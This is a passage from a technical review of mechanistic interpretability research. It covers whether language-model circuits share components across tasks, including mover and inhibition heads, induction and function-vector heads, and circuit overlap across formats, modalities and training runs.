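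The four tasks tend to share heads where they share steps. Tasks that end by copying something from an earlier position use many of the same mover heads. The greater-than task has to calculate its answer, and it mainly shares the heads that retrieve the number to compare. This pattern fits the simplest explanation for a shared component, which is that the tasks have part of an algorithm in common, and it doesn't require a central core.

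### Repairing the colour circuit

The inhibition heads are active during the colour task, but they attend to all three colour words and to the answer in the solved example, without favouring the wrong ones. Their signal is unhelpful, since replacing it with one from another prompt increased the model's preference for the right colour by 1 to 3%. The negative mover, 19.1, places most of its attention on the first token, which usually means that a head is inactive.

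Merullo and colleagues forced these four heads to split their attention evenly between the two wrong colours, to mimic how the heads behave in the name task. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Adjusting only the three inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and adjusting only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%.

The accuracy figures need careful interpretation because the experimenters had to know the answer to choose which colours to suppress. The negative mover's share of the improvement is unsurprising, since it lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Making it attend to two wrong answers should leave the right one ahead, even without the rest of the circuit.

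The inhibition heads provide better evidence, since they work mainly by changing what other heads do. After the intervention, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The heads that gained most tended to be those that had affected the output most before the intervention (rank correlation 0.69). This is what the name circuit predicts. The connection from inhibition heads to movers evidently works for colours as well as names, although the model doesn't use it well without the intervention.

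Merullo and colleagues suspect that information about which object the question is about arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use, because the content gatherers sit in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13. A model with recurrent loops could use this information on a second pass.

### How close the shared routine comes to a hub

The mover heads recur across several tasks, but it is less clear whether they are necessary. Wang and colleagues removed all the main movers in GPT-2 Small at once, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They identified eight of these backup heads, some of which copy little in the intact model.

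Mover heads meet part of the test for integration. They receive control signals from inhibition heads in one task and content gatherers in another, and the content they copy changes with the prompt. But Merullo and colleagues identified them by their direct effect on the prediction, the last step of the computation. A hub in Shanahan's sense would also have to send its results to many other processes.

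The link between inhibition heads and movers is a more interesting candidate, and the same team examined it more closely in GPT-2 Small. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, started from a score for how strongly one head's output should affect another head, calculated from the weights alone:

$$\text{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F\,\lVert W_2 \rVert_F}$$

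Here $W_1$ is the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes, $W_2$ is the matrix that determines where the later head attends, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ measures a matrix's overall size. For whole heads the score was mostly noise. They therefore split each head's matrix into 64 simpler pieces, each of which can write along only one direction:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The signal then became clear. One piece of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces when paired with mover head 9.9. One or two pieces also dominated each of the other inhibition heads.

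These directions carry a position. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with a point on its line. One end of the line made the mover avoid whichever name came first, and the other end made it avoid the second. The replacement came from the weights and contained no information about the names, so the signal points to a position regardless of which name is there.

They then tried a task in which the prompt lists several objects, repeats all but one in a different order, and leaves the model to name the missing one. The inhibition heads were active here too. Varying the signals of three inhibition heads together gave a three-dimensional space in which different regions directed the mover to different items on the list. With around nine or ten items, the regions became small and began to break up. Setting the signal to the region for the correct item raised accuracy from 64%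 to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the same as the unaided model's accuracy with four.

This channel has some of the properties that the brain theories require. It performs the same operation in tasks with different content, and list items compete for its limited capacity. However, it is known to carry information only about which position to copy from or avoid, and only to mover heads. That is much narrower than a workspace through which arbitrary processes can influence each other.

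### Changing the prompt

If the name circuit works by discarding repeated names, it should fail when both names are repeated. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested GPT-2 Small on prompts that name John and Mary, mention Mary again in a short extra sentence, and end with "John gave a drink to". The model still ranked "Mary" above "John" about 89% of the time. The circuit on its own even did better than the whole model, with a logit difference in favour of the right name of 2.72, compared with 2.12 for the model. When the prompt mentioned "Mary" a third time, the gap widened, with 3.17 for the circuit and 1.23 for the model.

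The test itself produced this advantage. To run a circuit alone, experimenters replace everything outside it with average activations. Here, this removed the paths from the extra mentions of "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads. The heads could detect only the repetition of "John", so the circuit always correctly suppressed that name. The same artefact could affect any study that runs one task's circuit on another task and treats a high score as evidence of a shared mechanism.

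Nainani and colleagues then searched for a new circuit for each kind of sentence. Both searches recovered all 26 original heads and all 110 original edges, plus ten new edges for each extra mention of the correct name. The new circuits reproduced 77% and 78% of the model's preference. The heads kept their roles, and the new edges carried in the new information. Reuse is therefore almost complete when a prompt gains a sentence or two.

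### Changing the model

The overlap between the heads used for names and those used for colours shrinks in larger versions of GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task and found five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of GPT-2 XL's top ten heads for names play the same role in both tasks, four as movers and one as a negative mover. Larger models have more heads that can do the same job, so counting shared heads could miss a shared procedure.

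Models from other families differ more. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, studied the name task in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many MLP blocks. Xu selected groups of heads by where they attend and ablated each group. Before ablation, the models' accuracies were 90.4%, 87.8% and 58.6%, respectively. The table gives the change in percentage points.

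| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |

The kind of head that matters most differs in each model. In Pythia, it is the previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. Ablating these heads in the other two models improves accuracy. Xu concludes that researchers should work out the circuit separately for every model.

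The table probably exaggerates the differences. Ablating Pythia's movers alone did no damage, but ablating them together with the inhibition heads caused a 53-point drop and made the model prefer the wrong name. That would make sense if each group can partly compensate for the loss of the other, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 Small. In OLMoE, ablating the inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. Movers and inhibition heads thus seem to contribute in all three models, but to very different degrees.

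Xu ran three more tasks: greater-than, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. On all three, ablating OLMoE's previous-token heads did more damage than ablating the heads selected for the task, with losses of 6, 58 and 38 points. These heads are a candidate for a shared core because they matter for three different tasks. But performance on the name task improved without them, and tracking what came before each word may support the model's processing in general.

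Papers still disagree about how well GPT-2 Small does the name task. Wang and colleagues found that it prefers the right name on 99.3% of prompts, while Xu reports 57% and says the model cannot do the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives an accuracy of 79.7%. Differences in prompts and scoring may explain some of the spread. Xu's comparison of the three larger models doesn't depend on the GPT-2 Small figure.

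Another way to check whether copying and inhibition are separate parts is to see when each develops during training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed the name task through the training of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early on, all three models favour the repeated name for a period. At the low point, the smallest model chooses correctly only 32% of the time. By then, some heads already copy the repeated name, but the head that later suppresses it has barely developed.

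Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the finished suppressing head into each model at its low point. This alone produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that training would eventually bring. The two parts develop at different times and can be transplanted separately, which fits the finding that GPT-2 Medium pairs the same movers with inhibition heads in one task and with content gatherers in another.

### Changing the wording and format

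In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested whether heads found with meaningless symbols also matter for ordinary sentences. They gave Pythia-410M strings of Bs and Cs in varying proportions and selected the eight heads that best explained how the proportions shifted the model's preference between "yes" and "no". They then gave the model sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and asked it whether more of them supported one state than the other.

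The model answered 77.2% of these questions correctly. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads selected on the reports themselves. The symbol heads therefore play a partial role in the second task. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, they may help weigh the evidence or only help write "yes" or "no". The same uncertainty applies to the mover heads, because tasks with similar answers can share heads near the output without sharing the earlier reasoning.

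Reuse also depended on what else changed. Li and colleagues tested a different set of heads, selected on another pair of answer words. The effect survived when they reworded the cue at the end of the prompt, but it often failed to carry over to new answer words. In a scan of 1,024 combinations of symbol ordering and answer pair, only 6% met their standard for strong reuse.

Even for the same sum, a model can use largely different parts when the notation changes. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, compared 13 models on problems written in digits and in words. They took the top 1% of MLP neurons for each format as its circuit. The digit circuit had an average Jaccard index of 0.145 with the English circuit, 0.078 with the Spanish and 0.069 with the Italian. Two random sets of that size would have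 an index of about 0.005.

Those small overlaps predicted performance. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits and fell to 36.4%, 17.9% and 6.8% for the three languages, in the same order as the overlap. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit also did better on English sums (a correlation of 0.75). The overlap indices are hard to compare with the much higher 78% for names and colours, because neurons are far smaller units than heads. The models also often failed at the verbal sums, so their circuits for those sums may not have been doing arithmetic properly. de Varda and colleagues also caution that their method shows which neurons two formats share, not what those neurons compute.

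## Induction heads and the shared copying mechanism

Induction heads appear in the GPT-2 circuits for names, colours and greater-than. They were the first components that researchers proposed as a general-purpose part of language models, and their mechanism is unusually well understood.

### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

Take the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token. The model should predict C, because C followed B the first time. Two heads in different layers produce this prediction:

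1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity across. The stream at the first C now records that the token here is C and that the token before it was B.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the final B forms a query that matches any position whose preceding token was B. The first C matches, so the head attends there.
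3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the score of C.

The procedure works whatever A, B and C are, so it also works on random tokens that never occurred together in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, build their definition on this. They give the model a repeated random sequence and count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that came next last time and raises that token's score. The usual measure of the attention part takes a block of $s$ random tokens, repeats it, and averages the attention $A$ that the head pays to the right place:

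$$\text{prefix matching} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

Position $s+i$ holds the second copy of token $i$, and position $i+1$ holds the token that followed the first copy.

A model with one layer can't do this, since no earlier head has marked the positions. Olsson and colleagues removed that obstacle by letting each head mix the key at each position with the key at the previous one. One-layer models then developed an in-context learning ability they otherwise lack, and deeper models developed it earlier in training.

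The previous-token head has one property of a hub, because several later heads read what it writes. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) scored every possible connection in GPT-2 Small from the weights alone, using the same kind of score that Merullo and colleagues used for inhibition heads. Previous-token head 4.11 was the strongest writer into the keys of all five induction heads. But it supplies the same kind of information every time, which token came before, so it broadcasts information without integrating it.

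Wang also grouped the heads by how strongly their weights connect them. One group of 30 contained all five induction heads and two of the three main mover heads from the name circuit. Fixing the whole group's outputs at their averages removed 94.7% of the model's gain from seeing a random sequence twice. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, and fixing random groups with the same number of heads in each layer typically removed 1.9%. Over a third of the copying ability remains without the heads that pass the standard test, and other heads in the group seem to provide most of it.

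### From copying to in-context learning

In-context learning is the use of information in the prompt to improve predictions. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads form in a short window, when in-context learning also improves sharply. Barez and colleagues put the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

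For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational, and Olsson and colleagues called their case "preliminary and indirect". They also suggested an alternative explanation, that the window might be when a model first learns to combine layers, in which case induction heads would be one of several mechanisms that become possible together.

The argument that induction heads serve many tasks rests on a few examples from a model with 13 billion parameters. One head that copies random sequences also worked across languages. As the model read a sentence in French or German, the head attended to the word in the earlier English version whose translation should come next. Another head helped with an invented puzzle in which each line, such as "purple frog" or "March snake", carries a number that depends on whether it combines a colour or a month with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of that head's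 attention went to earlier lines of the same type as the current one.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) later showed how one such head works in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In a rhyming poem, the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its query and key match on the vowel sound instead of the token, but the copying step is the same as in literal induction. Other heads match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". The heads all perform the same operation, but what counts as a match depends on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. This is good evidence that induction is more general than copying, though it comes from a handful of heads.

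The larger claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning, has held up less well. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Many researchers instead use the term for few-shot learning, where the prompt gives several worked examples of a task and the model must complete a new one. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that the two abilities depend on different heads.

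They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which write a compact representation of the task that the examples illustrate. To find them, the experimenter averages a head's output over many prompts for one task, giving $\bar a$. A second prompt $\tilde p$ has its example answers shuffled, so that it no longer shows what the task is. The head's score is how much inserting $\bar a$ raises the model's probability $f$ of the right answer $y$:

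$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of induction heads with the top 2% of function-vector heads in 12 models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the rest. Still, heads of each kind tend to score fairly high on the measure for the other, which had confused earlier ablation studies. In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads seriously hurt accuracy even when the top induction heads were spared. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more in all but the smaller models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports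 the same division in three other models.

Induction heads might be a stage that models have to pass through. In the Pythia models, they appear around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appear around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads begin as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They suspect that induction helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, with their induction scores falling as their attention spreads.

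Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the developmental link by training a one-billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors wherever induction could have supplied the answer, which was 31.7% of the training tokens. After 5,000 steps, the model correctly continued repeated random sequences only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. A control that ignored errors at the same number of randomly chosen positions scored 93.5%, so the drop was not simply due to learning from fewer tokens.

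The model learned few-shot tasks anyway. On 34 tasks that require the model to produce the answer itself, such as naming a capital, its average accuracy at the end of training was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When Şahin and colleagues left out examples that happened to share the right answer, it did better than the normal model, with 22.1% against 15.1%. Function-vector heads also formed. The training weakened induction heads but did not eliminate them, so they may still help somewhat, but a model can evidently learn tasks from examples without the sudden rise of copying.

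Function-vector heads are the better candidate for a hub because their output depends on the task and later layers can use it. Yin and Steinhardt added up the top heads' average outputs for a task, then inserted the sum a third of the way through the model as it processed prompts with shuffled answers. This restored nearly normal accuracy in most models. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that heads involved in continuing abstract patterns also write something that works as a function vector. It is less clear that any single head does this for every task, because the selection score is an average over 37 tasks and a head could rank high by mattering a great deal for only a few.

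### One copying task, many circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses a simple copying task to test whether a model uses the same circuit for common and rare words. Each prompt has a five-word prefix, a target word, ten other words, and the prefix again. The words are random, and the model has to produce the target. In four of the conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single band of frequency in the training data. A fifth condition mixes the four bands in their natural proportions. Five Pythia models and three fresh datasets per condition gave 75 circuits.

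The study used ACDC to find its circuits. ACDC starts from the full graph and deletes an edge whenever replacing its activation with one from an altered prompt barely changes the output. The circuits differed between word-frequency bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were slightly bigger. From the edges alone, a researcher might conclude that these models copy rare and common words differently.

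Most of the difference between circuits from different bands came from the search. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, these circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.366, but two circuits for the same band reached only 0.385. The likely reason is that some routes do the same job, so ACDC can delete either one but must then keep the other, and small differences in the data can determine which it deletes. Edges found in only one band's circuits were also poor evidence of specialisation, since around 90% of them appeared in just one of the three searches. Adding one band's edges to those shared by all bands helped the other bands 81 to 97% as much as it helped that band.

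The study defines the universal core as the edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions. In every model, previous-token heads were overrepresented in this core, with odds of belonging to it 3.7 to 14.4 times those of other heads. For heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the target, which is the induction pattern, the odds ratio was at least 6.3 in the four larger models. In the largest model, all 25 of these heads were in the core. Heads that mostly attend to the first token, and so do little copying, were underrepresented.

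Keeping only the core's edges gave a less tidy result:

| Pythia model | Circuit edges in the universal core | Circuit accuracy retained by the core alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 74% | 71% |
| 160M | 51% | 67% |
| 410M | 36% | 53% |
| 1B | 39% | 45% |
| 1.4B | 27% | 14% |

In the largest model, the edges common to every circuit were nearly useless on their own. A looser core, which keeps any edge found in at least three of the five conditions, recovers nearly all of the accuracy in the four larger models. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement showed the same contrast. Studies that define a shared core as only the parts that appear in every circuit are therefore likely to miss parts that matter, and to miss more of them in models with more redundancy.

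Two checks make it unlikely that the bands use separate mechanisms. In the first, replacing the stream at the end of one prompt with the stream from a prompt in another band made the model output the second prompt's target at least 94% of the time, again excluding the smallest model. The second check used small transformers trained on a task where one cue calls for copying and another for recalling a memorised pairing. Six of them demonstrably used different components for the two cues. In those six, the circuits for the two cues had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches under one cue, and the edges specific to one cue gave no benefit on the other. The method can evidently detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

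But all five conditions require the same computation, so this core gives little evidence about whether components recur across unrelated tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* summarises a somewhat broader result from a 2024 study by Dutta and colleagues of step-by-step reasoning in Llama-2 7B. Heads selected only for inductive reasoning also kept accuracy above 90% on the decision-making and copying steps, although these are all parts of one reasoning problem.

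### Successor heads and retrieval heads

Models also have reusable heads for operations other than copying. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes heads that map a token to the next one in a natural order, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or one number to the next. These heads occur in models of different sizes and designs. They rely on a common set of features that represent a number's remainder after division by 10, and they help the models predict ordinary text containing such sequences. Gould and colleagues also found that the heads perform unrelated functions.

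Retrieval heads fetch facts from long prompts. The standard test is to hide a short sentence in a long irrelevant text and ask the model about that sentence. As *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains, a head's retrieval score is how often it copies a token of the hidden sentence while the model writes its answer, and heads above a chosen threshold count as retrieval heads. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) reports that models keep using the same retrieval heads after further training on long texts or on chat. It also attributes the factual errors from some methods of compressing a model's stored context to the loss of these heads.

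It is doubtful that one set of heads handles retrieval in general. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score rewards only literal copying, so it can miss heads that find a paraphrase or a relevant passage, and that heads chosen this way transfer poorly between subject areas. Both kinds of head do a narrower job than a hub would, since each performs one recognisable step in the tasks that include it.

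### Whether a head is one unit

Luger and colleagues found a clear case of a head with several unrelated roles, located in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had found that the head helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, which the model reads as two tokens, and between the pieces of long words. The head's internal activations fall into separate clusters for the three behaviours. Circuit studies of dates and of line breaks would both include this head, but the overlap would not show that the two circuits share a mechanism.

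A head in the middle layers gave the opposite result. Researchers knew it for answering multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct option and copies its label. On ordinary text it does something similar with sentiment labels and speakers in a dialogue, and its activations form one continuous cloud. The features active in each situation are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together, so it responds to "correct answer" much as it does to other markers of relevant content. Luger and colleagues think the head has one general role, picking out the content the model is about to use, but they checked few examples and aren't fully convinced.

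This answer-selection head comes closest here to the single flexible mechanism that a hub requires. It also shows that two tasks can use perpendicular directions and still share an operation, though perpendicular directions don't prove sharing. In *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, researchers trained transformers on sequences generated by several independent hidden processes, so they knew exactly what the models had to compute. The models tracked each process in its own perpendicular part of the residual stream, yet individual heads often contributed to several processes at once. The task determines only the combined output of all the heads, so training can divide the work among them in many ways.

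Work on the weights and activations of other models also gives some reason to doubt that one head should be treated as one node. *Beyond Components* (2025) split head 9.6, one of the main mover heads in GPT-2 Small, into perpendicular directions. One detects the first token of a sequence, another responds to prominent entities, and a third separates meanings. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) broke a model's attention weights into learned parts and found that every query and key part spanned more than one head. Nonzero weights in several heads are weak evidence that the heads compute something jointly, but they add to the doubt.

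Even a confirmed role may cover only some of what a head does. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to a country when one of them does not. In 98% of cases, a third head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. But in ordinary text, many of the passages where this head is most active have no odd one out.

### Heads in separately trained models

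A hub that transformers need should reappear when the same model is retrained from a different random start. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small model designs up to 50 times each. They matched each head in one run to the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention patterns on 100 prompts. In a typical eight-layer model, the average similarity between matched heads fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth.

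Heads in the middle layers were the least reproducible in the deeper models. They were also the least similar to other heads in the same layer, which may explain part of their lower reproducibility, because a head with many near-copies is easier to match. In later layers, the heads that reappeared least tended to be more important to the model's predictions, although these correlations were small and noisy. Training with a standard form of weight decay, which keeps weights from growing large, made heads considerably more reproducible with almost no loss in performance.

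The comparison covers where heads attend but not what they write, so two heads with different attention patterns could still do the same job. The residual stream was more stable than the heads that feed it, which suggests that separately trained models reach similar intermediate results by dividing the work differently among their heads. Bali and colleagues measured the stream with a different statistic, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Different heads also seem to take over the same role during a single training run. Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed the name and successor circuits in Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they found that the algorithm stayed the same while the components carrying it out changed. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that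 specialised heads for such tasks also emerge after a similar number of tokens in models of different sizes. When searching for hubs across models, it would therefore be better to match heads by function than by position.

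## Related tasks: sequences, string edits, images and text, sycophancy and lying

If circuits share components because their tasks share steps, tasks that need almost the same computation should have heavily overlapping circuits. Researchers have compared several groups of such tasks and found that the overlap varies widely. Some of this variation may come from differences in how the studies measure overlap, but a model can also do the same work with different components.

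### Continuing numbers and months

In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) compared how GPT-2 Small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. A typical prompt gives three people's birth months as February, March and April, then stops before giving a fourth person's. The numbers went only from 1 to 12, to match the months.

To find each circuit, they removed heads and MLP blocks one at a time, replacing each output with its average over prompts that contained a scrambled sequence. They made a removal permanent if the model kept at least 80% of its performance, measured as the lead of the correct next item over the last item in the prompt.

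Heads 0.1, 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 mattered in all three circuits. Removing any one of them reduced a circuit's performance by between 28% and 79%, and removing the MLP block in layer 9 reduced it by more than 90%. Head 4.4 seems to pick out neighbouring members of a sequence. When the prompt contained months in order and numerals out of order, the head linked the months to one another but did not link the numerals. Head 7.11 carries this information to the end of the prompt, where head 9.1 attends to the latest item and promotes its successor. The MLP block in layer 9 is probably the main component that finds the next item, because the model's running prediction usually changes from wrong to correct at that block.

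Head 0.1, which also belongs to the indirect-object circuit, detects repeated tokens of any kind, and the prompts repeat the same few words around each item. Removing it damaged the number-word circuit more than removing any of the other three heads did. A component can therefore rank among the most important shared parts simply because the prompts have the same format.

Lan and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks, ablating everything outside the circuit. The table gives performance as a percentage of the intact model's.

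| Circuit kept | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Indirect object | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The numerals circuit continues sequences of months better than the months circuit does, but the months circuit does poorly on numerals. Number words seem to need the most components. Their circuit contains all but one of the heads in the numerals circuit, plus others. The indirect-object circuit fails on all three tasks even though it includes every MLP block, so the sequence tasks evidently need some of the heads it lacks.

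Lan and colleagues chose to concentrate on these three tasks because they matched. They also looked at decreasing sequences, the alphabet and the greater-than task, but found more differences than similarities. Even among the three, head 9.1 behaves somewhat differently. Given a number, it usually promotes the next number, but given "August" it promotes "eighth" and "ninth" instead of "September". A later component presumably turns the rank into a month.

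Llama-2-7B has heads with similar attention patterns, and ablation experiments tested whether arithmetic depends on the same circuits. Ablating all the heads in a sequence circuit (80 to 90 of the model's 1,024) ruined 92% to 100% of two-digit sums and subtractions. Ablating 100 random heads ruined 33% of the sums and 20% of the subtractions. This suggests that counting and arithmetic share heads, but the control is weak. The random sets excluded the heads common to all three circuits, and most heads in a large model matter little for any one task. Ablating heads that are equally important to an unrelated task would have been a fairer comparison.

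### Circuits that can be combined

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, avoided some of the uncertainty about which tasks are similar by training a model on tasks whose relationships they knew. Their transformer has 58 million parameters. One half reads an input string and the other writes the output. It learned ten operations, such as copying a string, reversing it, or swapping its first and last symbols.

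They worked at a much finer scale than whole heads, treating each number in the output of an attention or MLP module as a separate unit. For each operation, they trained a mask $m$ that either keeps an activation $z$ or replaces it with its average $\tilde z$:

$$z' = m \odot z + (1-m)\odot \tilde z$$

The training objective penalises keeping more activations and departing from the full model's output. In small transformers built by hand to perform four of the operations, the method recovered every neuron in the known circuits.

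Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. Much of this overlap may be due to chance, because the circuits are large. The largest keeps 39% of the model's activations, and two random sets of that size would have an index of about 0.24. Smaller sets would overlap less by chance, but some circuits may concentrate in the same modules, which would raise the chance level. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and moving its first symbol to the end had indices between 0.36 and 0.42, so they probably share something more specific.

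Yet those three circuits were worse at other operations than circuits with less overlap. The circuit for repeating a string did much better on another task, copying strings correctly 90% of the time, presumably because repeating a string includes copying it. However, the copying circuit could not repeat strings.

Such scores can mislead when two tasks have mostly the same output. Swapping the ends of a string leaves its middle unchanged, so the copying circuit scored 0.64 out of 1 for faithfulness on the swap task. At the positions where copying and swapping require different symbols, it scored 0.01.

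Mondorf and colleagues merged a circuit for repeating strings with one for reversing them, keeping every activation that belonged to either. The merged circuit could perform "echo", which copies a string and then adds its last symbol again, with 78% accuracy, though neither circuit could do so alone. They take this as a sign of modularity, but the merged circuit also contains more of the model than either part, which may explain some of the gain. Size can't be the whole explanation, since merging lowered the repeating circuit's accuracy on plain copying from 90% to 80%. The model also learned only these operations, so its parts may be more cleanly separated than those of a general language model.

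### The same question about a text and an image

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared the circuits that Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B use for text and image versions of five tasks. In the counting task, for example, a model counts the bananas in a list of words or in a picture. The other tasks covered arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people or landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

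Each unit was one attention head or MLP neuron at one position in the prompt. This let them divide a circuit into three stages: reading the data (the list or picture), processing the question, and generating the answer at the last token. They corrected the Jaccard index $J$ for chance by comparing it with the index $J_r$ for random circuits of the same sizes:

$$J_{\text{norm}} = \frac{J-J_r}{1-J_r}$$

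A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means identical circuits. Overlap averaged 0.18 overall. It was close to zero for reading the data, 0.12 for processing the question and 0.38 for generating the answer. The low overlap for the data is unsurprising, since words and pieces of an image are very different inputs. The low overlap for the question is more surprising, because its wording is almost the same in both versions.

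Nikankin and colleagues then exchanged one stage at a time between the text and image circuits. Exchanging the question-processing or answer-generating components barely reduced faithfulness, while exchanging the data-reading components reduced it as much as substituting random ones. They interpret the successful exchanges as redundancy, with different components implementing similar functions. But the few shared components may account for most of the computation in those stages, and the exchange would have left them in place.

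Another experiment supports the idea that text and images feed into common processing. The model's representation of an image resembles that of the equivalent text only in later layers, after other positions have already read from it. Nikankin and colleagues copied these later image representations back into earlier layers and ran the model from there. This raised accuracy on the image tasks by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about a third of the gap with text. The same change usually helped less on the text versions.

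This arrangement resembles the workspace theories in one respect: specialised inputs lead to processing that works for both. But most of the components differ, so a search for parts that recur in every circuit would find little of it.

### Arithmetic in digits and in words

De Varda and colleagues found that their 13 models did better on sums in words when their word and digit circuits overlapped more. They also asked whether the digit circuit could predict which individual problems a model would solve. A circuit chosen for producing the right answer would be misleading on problems the model usually gets wrong, so they used the model's own answers, right or wrong, to opposite problems such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. A neuron scored highly if it helped move the model from one answer to the other.

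For each problem written in words, they added up the scores of the neurons in the digit circuit. The total was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones in every model and language with at least 30 correct answers. The models almost always failed problems that barely engaged the digit circuit. They were more likely to solve problems that engaged it strongly, but they still got some wrong, so a low total predicts failure better than a high total predicts success.

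The scores are gradient-based estimates, so de Varda and colleagues checked them by patching activations directly. They ran the model on the opposite problem and set the digit circuit's neurons to their values from the original problem. The more this restored the model's preference for its original answer, the more likely the model was to have solved the problem. This held in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and patching random neurons from the same layers was much less predictive.

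Patching shows that these neurons affect the answer, but not that engaging them makes the answer right, since some problems might both engage the circuit strongly and be easy for other reasons. Circuit overlap also predicts accuracy only modestly. Across models, the correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, and the Italian result was not statistically significant. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model's uncertainty about its next token explained about as much of the variation between English problems as the circuit did, and much more of the variation between Spanish problems.

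Any two tasks might share these neurons. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) included a control for this in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* They extracted circuits from five models for arithmetic in digits and in words, for grammar and vocabulary tasks, and for writing out an arithmetic expression without solving it. They built the circuits from edges, keeping the top 2.5% by EAP-IG score for the main circuits.

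Circuit overlap followed the computation more closely than the wording. The circuits for arithmetic in digits and in words overlapped relatively heavily and had similar success on other tasks. The circuits for solving an expression and for merely writing out the same expression were not especially similar. Arithmetic and language circuits shared little and mostly could not do each other's tasks.

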